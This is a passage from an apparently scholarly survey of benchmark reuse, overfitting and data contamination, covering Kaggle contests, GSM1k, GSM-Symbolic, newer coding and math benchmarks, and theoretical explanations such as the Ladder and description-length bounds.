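A contest with little inflation can still mislead about which entry is best. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They compared the spread of the differences between public and private scores with the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark. The spread was larger than the lead in five contests and smaller in two. In the remaining contest, on finding collapsed lungs, private scores were lower than public ones by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this overfitting, although they note that such a shift can also come from a difference between the two sets of data.

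Public and private scores can also agree when both are wrong. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, consider overfitting a smaller problem than leakage, in which the data accidentally reveal the answers. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so entrants could work out the answers from the file timestamps. The organisers had also generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the real background noise, which left a detectable trace. Flaws like these raise both scores together, so the gap between them stays small.

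Contamination adds to the problem. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information from standard Kaggle test sets.

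## GSM1k: newly written problems for testing language models

Contamination makes results from fresh test sets harder to interpret for language models, because it can produce the same gap between old and new scores as adaptive overfitting. The main study of this problem concerns GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems that the AI company OpenAI released in 2021, with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. A typical problem is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The problems require only the four basic operations, and the answers are nearly always positive whole numbers.

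Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a fresh replicate called GSM1k for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems and kept the set private.

### Matching the new problems to the old

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with about the same number of solution steps and had to write a new one with about as many steps. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number of steps by counting the calculations marked in each GSM8K solution. Writers could not use language models or paraphrase the examples. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer without seeing it, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, which can make problems harder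 for models, so Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 problems to match the sizes of GSM8K's answers, leaving 1,205.

Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems were tested on whether they could tell the two sets apart. They looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking the odd one out. They found the new problem in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would find it in 20%. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, people recognised the new problem in only about 2% of the groups and guessed in the rest.

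Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets by having 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. With so few people, and standard deviations of about one problem, this check could miss a moderate difference. The researchers also scored GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets. But GPT-2's largest version solves fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores would barely differ even if one set were harder.

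As with ImageNetV2, two sets that are about equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8K, since the second solver's check would have removed ambiguous problems. In that case, the old scores are inflated by more than the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k.

### Losses by model family

Zhang and colleagues scored 63 models on both sets. Each prompt gave five solved problems from GSM8K's training set before the question, and a program took the last number in the reply as the answer. The table gives the main model families' losses from the final version of the paper. A negative loss means the model did better on GSM1k.

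| Family | Models | Smallest and largest loss (points) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 2.0 |
| CodeLlama | 11 | −0.7 to 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 to 2.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | under 0.1 |
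| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −0.8 |

Yi-6B-Chat lost the most, falling from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time scored nearly the same on both tests. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k. At the 95% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction. So some of the losses are real, but a loss of two or three points for a single model usually can't be distinguished from sampling error.

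These losses are smaller than those in the paper's first version, which people still quote. In that version, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 problems and singled out Phi and Mistral as the most overfitted families, with losses of almost 10 points. For the final version, they used 45 fewer problems and raised the limit on reply length from 256 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments), because the old limit had cut some models off before they reached an answer. The maximum drop fell to 8 points, and the largest loss for any Phi-3 model is now 4.4.

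The scoring program also marks a correct answer wrong if the model presents it in an unexpected way. Claude 3 Opus got 82.4% on GSM1k in the paper, but 95.2% on Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people read the replies and picked out the final answers. This problem affects the scores themselves more than the difference between a model's scores on the two sets, since the program scores both sets the same way. Zhang and colleagues checked some models by hand and repeated the comparison with other example problems, and the general pattern held.

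### Why a strong model can show no gap

Memorised answers add little to the score of a model that could have solved the problems anyway. Suppose a model solves a share $a$ of new problems and has memorised the answers to a random share $m$ of the old ones. It gets all the memorised problems right and solves the rest at its usual rate, so its old score is

$$m + (1-m)\,a = a + m(1-a)$$

and the inflation is $m(1-a)$. The two base models in the Llama 3 family, which have had only general training on text, solve 44.8% and 80.6% of GSM1k. If both had memorised 10% of GSM8K's test answers, the smaller model's old score would be inflated by 5.5 points and the larger one's by 1.9. The actual losses are 5.4 and 1.1 points, and the second has a standard error of 1.6. The same amount of memorisation could therefore explain both. For GPT-4o, it would produce a gap of only 0.7 points, less than the standard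 error of about one point.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps of the strongest models. The models' developers may have kept test data out of training more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on test data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This evidence is thin, since Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, a Mistral model with nearly the same GSM1k score, lost 2.6 points, and the two results could differ by chance. But the arithmetic above supports the view that a strong model's small gap does not show that its training data were clean.

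The models with large gaps could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved just over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Leaked problems, imitations and checkpoints

A developer can inflate a GSM8K score relative to GSM1k in at least three ways:

- **Leaked test items.** The test problems end up in the training data, which is contamination.
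- **Imitation problems.** The developer trains on large numbers of problems that resemble GSM8K.
- **Checkpoint selection.** The developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages of training, and releases the one with the best GSM8K score.

Only checkpoint selection uses the scores, so only that is adaptive overfitting.

To look for leaked items, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of GSM8K's test problems. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities and divided by the number of characters $c$:

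$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. The paper's text gives a rank correlation of 0.36 with a p-value of 0.03, but its abstract calls the same number $r^2$, which would imply a correlation of 0.6. The p-value fits the lower figure better, because a correlation of 0.6 across dozens of models would give a much smaller p-value. The relationship is therefore modest, with a squared correlation of about 0.13. A model may also assign high probability to GSM8K's text because it was trained on many similar problems, even if it never saw the test set.

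Several models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest value and its Instruct version the highest, yet they lost about the same, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models had high values but almost no gap, and their public training data contain a very small number of GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL lost 7.2 points despite a fairly low value. Its developers trained it with a reward model, a second model that had learned from synthetic data to score each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct GSM8K solutions, even if the test problems never appeared in training.

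There is more direct evidence of leaks for some newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test problem, then making them keep writing past the end of their answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other GSM8K test problems that were not in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of the test set this way, including the reference answers, with no differences except in capitalization and spacing. The other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. ERNIE scores 91.2% on GSM8K, but would score 17.2% if every leaked problem were marked wrong. The lower score is not an estimate of its real ability, because it could probably solve many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

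Such an experiment can prove that test problems leaked into the training data but can't rule it out, because a model may benefit from problems that it doesn't reproduce. A direct check would need the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that outsiders have no access to these data and that developers of most models publish no figures on the overlap.

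Training on imitations of GSM8K problems is harder to detect with a replicate such as GSM1k. If GSM1k matches GSM8K, practice on similar problems should raise both scores about equally, and the gain on new problems is real. Imitations produce a gap in scores only if they resemble GSM8K more closely than GSM1k does, for example because they are reworded GSM8K training problems. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that a gap in scores cannot distinguish memorisation from imperfect matching or from overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. It proposes also examining the model's internal activations, after first checking whether superficial features alone can tell the two sets apart.

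Nobody has measured how much checkpoint selection contributed to these gaps, but a rough estimate is possible. If a model solves 44% of the problems, its score on GSM8K's 1,319 test items has a standard error of 1.4 points. If a developer chose the highest-scoring of 30 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, its GSM8K score would be about 2.8 points (2.0 standard errors) too high. Successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. Selection on this scale could explain a gap like Mistral's but probably not losses of six to eight points, unless the developer searched far more widely or used the scores to guide further training.

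GSM1k is therefore only partly a study of adaptive overfitting. Its results suggest that leaks explain some of the gaps and that indirect exposure through synthetic data contributed to Math-Shepherd's. Zhang and colleagues mention checkpoint selection as another possible cause but have no evidence that isolates it. They did find large drops in accuracy among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Selection by score could plausibly have caused these drops, but so could heavy training on imitations of benchmark problems.

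### Training on the test task

Practice on similar problems can distort comparisons between models far more than the GSM1k gaps suggest. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the task during training, and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. It includes adding question-and-answer data to the general training text. It also includes choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

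They compared models from before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, and $r$ is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above $r$ once $\log C$ passes the threshold $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. On GSM8K it was 19 points, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 points.

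Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant half point on both benchmarks. Older models gained much more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

A second experiment deliberately recreated the advantage using only older models. Copies trained on the task data beat the originals by 22 points on GSM8K, but the difference almost disappeared once all the models were trained further on the task.

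Leaked test items are unlikely to be the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, when the model's answer was the ending it gave the highest probability. When they presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

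A new test set in the same format would not reveal this effect, just as a new SQuAD test set would not reveal that a lead comes from SQuAD's training data. A model that has practised school arithmetic does solve more new problems of that kind, so neither score is necessarily inflated. But it would be a mistake to treat a 19-point lead as evidence of a better training method or more general reasoning ability. Giving the models equal extra training avoids this mistake, though the scores then measure what a model can learn rather than how well it works as released.

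### How GSM-Symbolic differs from a replicate

Unlike GSM1k, whose problems are new, GSM-Symbolic consists of altered copies of GSM8K problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 problems. The table shows results for six of the 25 models they tested. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 50 sets.

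| Model | 100 original problems | Altered copies | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% ± 3.0 | −7.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 82.5% ± 2.9 | −6.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% ± 3.5 | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% ± 3.4 | −5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% ± 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% ± 2.9 | +0.6 |

Altered copies keep the same story and required steps, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a different mix of problem types. But they don't estimate accuracy on the whole population of problems. If developers had selected a model that happened to be good at these 100 kinds of problem, it would also be good at the copies, and the inflated score would go unnoticed. A model that has memorised the method of a leaked solution can also apply it to new numbers.

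The two designs can give different results for the same model. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points on GSM1k but none on the altered copies. Chance may be part of the reason, because a score on 100 problems has a standard error of over four points. The test conditions also differed slightly.

A copy can also be harder than its original. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in accuracy as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They meant to keep the numbers in a similar range, but the problem they use to illustrate their method has an original answer of 14, and its template draws answers between 85 and 200. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers in the altered problems are systematically larger than those in the originals.

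Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models with a method that treats the 50 versions of a problem as related rather than independent. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and the larger numbers explained half of those changes. In a separate test with four differently worded prompts, five of the eight models showed no significant change with any of the prompts. Some models seem sensitive to small alterations, but the 2024 scores don't support a general conclusion about how language models reason.

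### Newer tests in mathematics and coding

School arithmetic problems no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% on GSM1k in 2024, and Scale AI retired the GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025. The problems are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository, so the training data of newer models may include them.

Math competitions supply new problems every year that are harder than GSM1k's. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is for strong US high-school students, and researchers often use its past exams as a benchmark. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy fell from 58.5% on exams from 1983 to 2024 to 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

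Most of this drop came from problems on which the model never finished its reasoning. It reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and every conclusion on a new problem was correct. It also answered 6.6% of the unfinished old problems correctly, perhaps from memory, but this adds only 2.5 points to the old score. The new problems may have been harder. A model might also finish more quickly on problems it has seen before, so memory could have played a larger role. The new score is based on 30 problems and has a standard error of nearly nine points.

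*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) later reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 96.4% on AIME 2025 when it reasoned at length before answering, and 10.0% when it didn't. By then the problems had been public for over a year, so they were no longer a fresh test.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, generate a private test from new research papers every six months and publish it after use. Models have to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. Liang and colleagues compare each model's score with its score on public benchmarks in the same field, dividing the difference between the two scores by their average. A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one would get a value of 40/60 ≈ 0.67. But reordering sentences from a mathematics paper is a different task from solving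 a mathematics problem, so a high value may only mean that the private task is harder.

Some coding benchmarks also use new tasks without matching them to an older benchmark. *Code2Bench* (2025) takes its tasks only from code added to public projects after May 2025, which is later than the training data of all ten models it tests. This protects against contamination but doesn't show how inflated the scores on an older benchmark are. Scores vary much more between models on DeepSWE, a set of newly written software tasks, than on the older SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and 0% on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5, the leader in May 2026, scored 70%. VentureBeat suggests that weaker models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tasks. Harder tasks alone could produce the same result,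 so Haiku's 39-point drop does not measure overfitting.

MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for instance by demanding lowercase file names, and updates the tests to match. In a rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models depend on features of the familiar tasks, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

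The same work looks for traces of leaked tests in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the results. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions do not specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges from the hidden test. A model could guess conventional ranges, but guessing is a less convincing explanation for the increase from one task to nine.

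A coding score can also be too high because the tests accept faulty programs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to real software. The five leading agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Because the tasks themselves did not change, the drop is evidence of poor construct validity, meaning that the old score did not fully measure whether a repair worked. A fresh test set with equally lenient tests would also have produced inflated scores.

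## Why repeated reuse has usually done little harm

On the older benchmarks and on Kaggle, reuse seems to have inflated most scores by between 0.1 and 2 points. The coin-tossing analyst gained ten points from only 1,000 submissions. Researchers have probably tried thousands of models on ImageNet, so something in ordinary research must keep the inflation far below the worst case.

There are five main explanations. Researchers may react only to clear improvements, their models may make mostly the same mistakes, and tasks with many classes may be harder to overfit. People may also make limited use of old scores, and successful models may have short descriptions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt co-wrote the papers behind the first four, so those explanations don't come from four independent groups.

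### The Ladder: publishing only clear improvements

The majority-vote attack works because the leaderboard gives an exact score to every labeling, however poor. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to withhold most of this information. The organiser first picks a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point. In terms of accuracy, the rule is then:

1. The published best score starts below any possible accuracy.
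2. A participant submits a model, and the organiser computes its accuracy on the hidden test items.
3. If this accuracy beats the published best by more than $\eta$, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again, so the participant learns only that the new model did not clearly win.

With a step of one point, the best score can rise only about 100 times, no matter how many models people submit. A complete record of the feedback therefore only has to list which submissions raised the score and what the new scores were. For $k$ submissions, this record fits into $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits. Each new model depends on the test set only through this feedback, so the number of different models that the analyst could ever submit is at most 2 to the power of that number of bits. The union bound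 can cover them all. With a suitable step size, the published best score differs from the true accuracy of the best model so far by at most

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

with high probability, where $n$ is the number of test items. If the leaderboard publishes exact scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

This guarantee is too loose for comparing models. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the full theorem gives a margin of about 16 points at 95% confidence, which is more than the attack gains from exact scores. The guarantee's strength is that the margin grows slowly with the number of submissions. A million submissions raise it to only about 19 points, whereas an attacker with a million exact scores could work out nearly every answer.

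Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step size, which publishes a score if the new model's lead exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. They call this test a heuristic because the usual statistics do not hold for models chosen adaptively. In their mock competition, it kept the attacker's score within the range that the luckiest random labeling would reach anyway. When they reran 1,785 real submissions to the Kaggle photo-quality contest under this rule, the top ten hardly changed. On the private leaderboard, for example, only the sixth and eighth places swapped.

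Public benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no such rule, and everyone can see exact scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the rule anyway. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

This requires people to ignore small gains, which they do not always do. Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its CIFAR-10 score by 0.12 points. If the two versions agreed on 97.5% of the images, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{0.025/10{,}000} \approx 0.16$ points, and the Ladder would have withheld the new score. Yet the gain was real and was much larger on the new images.

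A reused test set is also better protected if everyone compares new models with the same published record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A research field in which each group tries to beat its own previous score is like a contest with many accounts.

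### Similar models count as fewer tries

The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score, as if two models never had misleading scores on the same test set. But if two models get the same items right and wrong, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy also overstates the other's. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity as the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong.

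"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if they had the same accuracies but made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Similarity between models reduces the bias from selecting the best score. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 75.6%, the average in this collection. On 50,000 images, the standard error of each score is 0.19 points. If the models' mistakes were independent, the best score would be about 0.62 points too high on average. If every two models have a similarity of 0.85, about 60% of the variance in their scores is shared. This shared variation moves all the scores together, so the best score would be only about 0.40 points too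 high because of selection.

Mania and colleagues measure the benefit of model similarity by how many models researchers can test before the chance of any score being off by more than one point reaches 5%. For models chosen in advance, the plain union bound allows 257,397 models on ImageNet, and a refined bound that uses the measured similarity allows about four times as many. Because the error margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, the refined bound would narrow a one-point margin by only about 0.04 points for a fixed number of models.

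A stronger assumption gives a much higher limit. If every model gets a certain group of easy images right and the models make independent mistakes on the rest, researchers could test about 100 million models. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that real models' mistakes on the harder images overlap too, so they expect the true limit to be even higher.

Automated tuning also produces similar models. Mania and colleagues trained 320 versions of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with random settings and found that their predictions agreed far more than chance would explain. They also ran DARTS, a program that uses earlier results to guide its search for good network designs. Twenty of its designs, picked at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average similarity of 97.5%, compared with the 93.8% similarity expected if their mistakes were independent. For these designs, the refined bound allows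 about ten times as many models as the plain one.

These figures all apply to models fixed in advance. For an adaptive search, Mania and colleagues prove a better bound only if a small set of representative models resembles every model the analyst might have tried, including those they would have tried if the scores had been different. They do not show that real research meets this condition.

### More classes make an attack weaker

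The worst-case results for reused test sets mostly concern yes/no questions, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Feldman and colleagues asked how much this helps. They consider an analyst who knows nothing about the labels, so that guessing among $m$ classes gives an accuracy of $1/m$. After $k$ exact scores on $n$ items, the highest score that this analyst can reach is, with high probability,

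$$\frac{1}{m} + O\!\left(\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\log n}{mn}},\ \frac{k\log n}{n}\right\}\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the number of classes grows, partly because the scores of random guesses vary less. On 10,000 items, their standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points with two classes, 0.3 with ten and 0.03 with 1,000. Chance gains are therefore smaller, and with $m$ classes the analyst needs at least $m$ times as many scores, up to constant and logarithmic factors, to reach the same inflation.

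Feldman and colleagues also generalised the voting attack to many classes. Its guaranteed gain is of order $\sqrt{k/(m^2n)}$, which falls by a factor of five when the number of classes rises from two to ten. They left open whether a better attack could match the upper bound. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, found one that matches it up to a logarithmic factor. Its gain falls by a factor of only $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ over the same range.

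Their attack is simplest with a single score. The analyst labels every item as class 1, keeps this labeling if at least $1/m$ of the answers are right, and otherwise switches every item to class 2. With more scores, the analyst divides the items into groups and does much the same for each group.

The benefit of having many classes soon disappears. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term of the bound, which does not depend on the number of classes, becomes the larger one after $n/m$ scores. This happens after about 1,000 scores on CIFAR-10 but after only 50 on ImageNet.

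Researchers also know much more than this analyst. A good ImageNet model often leaves only two or three plausible classes for an image, and Feldman and colleagues used this to attack ImageNet. Starting from a model with about 75% accuracy, they tried attacking only the images where the model was least confident and choosing only between its two highest-ranked classes. Their best attack used 5,000 scores and inflated accuracy by about three points. On yes/no items, the coin-tossing attack gains about ten points with the same ratio of scores to items. So ImageNet is harder to overfit than a test of yes/no items, but a deliberate attack can still do it.

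### Analysts who make limited use of old scores

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and combines them perfectly at the end. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study analysts with a more limited memory. They describe the analyst's knowledge after round $t$ as a list of numbers $h_t$, which changes with each new answer $a_t$ according to some rule $\psi_t$:

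$$h_{t+1} = \psi_t(h_t, a_t)$$

The next question depends only on this knowledge. Zrnic and Hardt then restrict the rule in one of two ways.

A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets. Any difference in past knowledge shrinks by at least a factor $\lambda < 1$ in each round. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect of an answer falls to less than a thousandth of its original size after ten more rounds. Because people and computers store numbers with limited precision, a small enough effect disappears completely, and only the most recent answers can influence the next question. For answers that are single numbers, such as accuracies, the error after $t$ questions is at most of order

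$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\log t}{n}}, \qquad K(\lambda) = \frac{\log(1/(1-\lambda))}{\log(1/\lambda)}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. For a fixed $\lambda$, this grows as slowly as the error for models chosen in advance. But $K$ is 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 22 for 0.9 and about 460 for 0.99, so the guarantee is weak if people forget slowly.

A *conservative* analyst gives each new answer less weight than the one before. Here too, the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of questions. Zrnic and Hardt compare the two types with recency bias and anchoring, two well-known habits of human judgement.

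Nobody has estimated $\lambda$ for a research community. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that the idea seems untestable and does not help anyone avoid or notice overfitting. Their own account of ImageNet suggests that forgetting is slow, since the later networks ResNet and DenseNet reused AlexNet's data preparation and its training and testing procedures. This fits a conservative analyst better than a progressive one. The theory also mainly assumes that the organiser adds random noise to the answers, while most leaderboards publish exact scores.

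### How many bits describe a network?

Arora and Zhang analyze the finished model rather than the people who built it. A model that can be described in $b$ bits is one of about $2^b$ possible models, so the union bound limits its inflation on a test set of $n$ examples to the order of $\sqrt{b/n}$. The description can leave out a neural network's millions of parameters, which would seem to make the bound useless, because other researchers can reproduce the result without them. They need only the training data and a description of the method to train their own copy from a new random start.

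The length of the description depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created. The referee knows everything discovered by then (*informed*) and nothing discovered since (*unbiased*). For example, the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is enough for this referee, because the technique is older than ImageNet. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it raised ImageNet scores, so the description must explain it in full, which takes about 100 bits.

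If a referee can reproduce a model from $b$ bits, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

$$p = \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\;p(1-p)\,\big(b+\log_2(5000/0.05)\big)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the error rate on the test set and 5,000 is the longest description allowed, in bits. The unknown $p$ is on both sides, so the bound is the value that solves the equation.

Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. They counted the English text at either one bit per character or ten bits per word. They also counted the descriptions with and without AlexNet's methods. The referee may be allowed to know those methods, because AlexNet's developers designed it on 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began. The table gives the shortest and longest counts, with top-5 error rates.

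| Model | Test error | Shortest description | Bound on true error | Longest description | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% | 980 bits | 10.35% |

Overfitting can therefore have inflated ResNet-152's score by at most 2.9 to 5.0 points. This is the only one of the five explanations that gives a limit for a particular published model, and it requires no assumption about how many models people tried. ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design, lost 7.8 points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNetV2. If its description is as long as ResNet-152's, the same formula gives at most 3.5 to 5.8 points of inflation, so at least two points of the drop must have a cause other than overfitting.

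The bound does not show that the actual inflation is small. The majority-vote attack needs only one bit per labeling, recording whether it scored above or below 50%. A referee with the same random number generator could rebuild the majority vote of 1,000 labelings from little more than 1,000 bits. On 50,000 yes/no items, that vote's score would be inflated by about 4.5 points. A description as long as ResNet-152's could therefore encode many choices that raise the score only by chance. But it specifies things such as layers and learning rates, and there are plausible reasons for these to work on any photographs.

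The Ladder's guarantee comes from the same kind of counting. Suppose researchers submitted 10,000 ImageNet models and reacted only to gains of at least one point. Accuracy rose by 26.4 points from AlexNet to PNASNet, so there were at most about 26 such gains. Each would take about 22 bits, so the feedback would fit into roughly 570 bits, within the range of Arora and Zhang's counts. Bertran, Roth and Wu have since tested the idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), using AI agents that must reproduce one another's models from very short prompts.

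### Checking the explanations against the evidence

Recht and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the lack of adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: an informal Ladder, and the limited range of models that standard training methods produce. They concede that their experiments give little reason to favour either. The mistakes that CIFAR-10 networks share hint at the second, but Recht and colleagues wanted data from more benchmarks, especially ones where overfitting does occur. Mania and colleagues think the various explanations probably work together.

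For CIFAR-10, model similarity has the most direct evidence, since Mania and colleagues measured it both in ordinary tuning and in an adaptive search. The Ladder fits less well, because researchers published and built on gains smaller than the noise. Having ten classes would somewhat weaken an attack on the test set. However, similarity also makes it more likely that any inflation is equal for all models, and a rebuilt test set can't detect equal inflation.

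All five explanations are compatible with the ImageNet results. The real gains were large, the models are similar, there are 1,000 classes, and a few hundred bits can describe the best-known networks. Because all five fit, ImageNet can't show which matters most. The late models' scores also remain uncertain by one or two points, which is more than the differences that most of the explanations predict.

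MNIST may not need a special explanation, because a large test set and a low error rate limit how much luck can raise a score, whatever researchers do. At an error rate of 1%, the standard error on 10,000 digits is 0.1 percentage points. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent mistakes would inflate its score by about 0.3 points, even if nobody used earlier scores to design later models. The gaps that Yadav and Bottou found range from 0.1 to 0.4 points.

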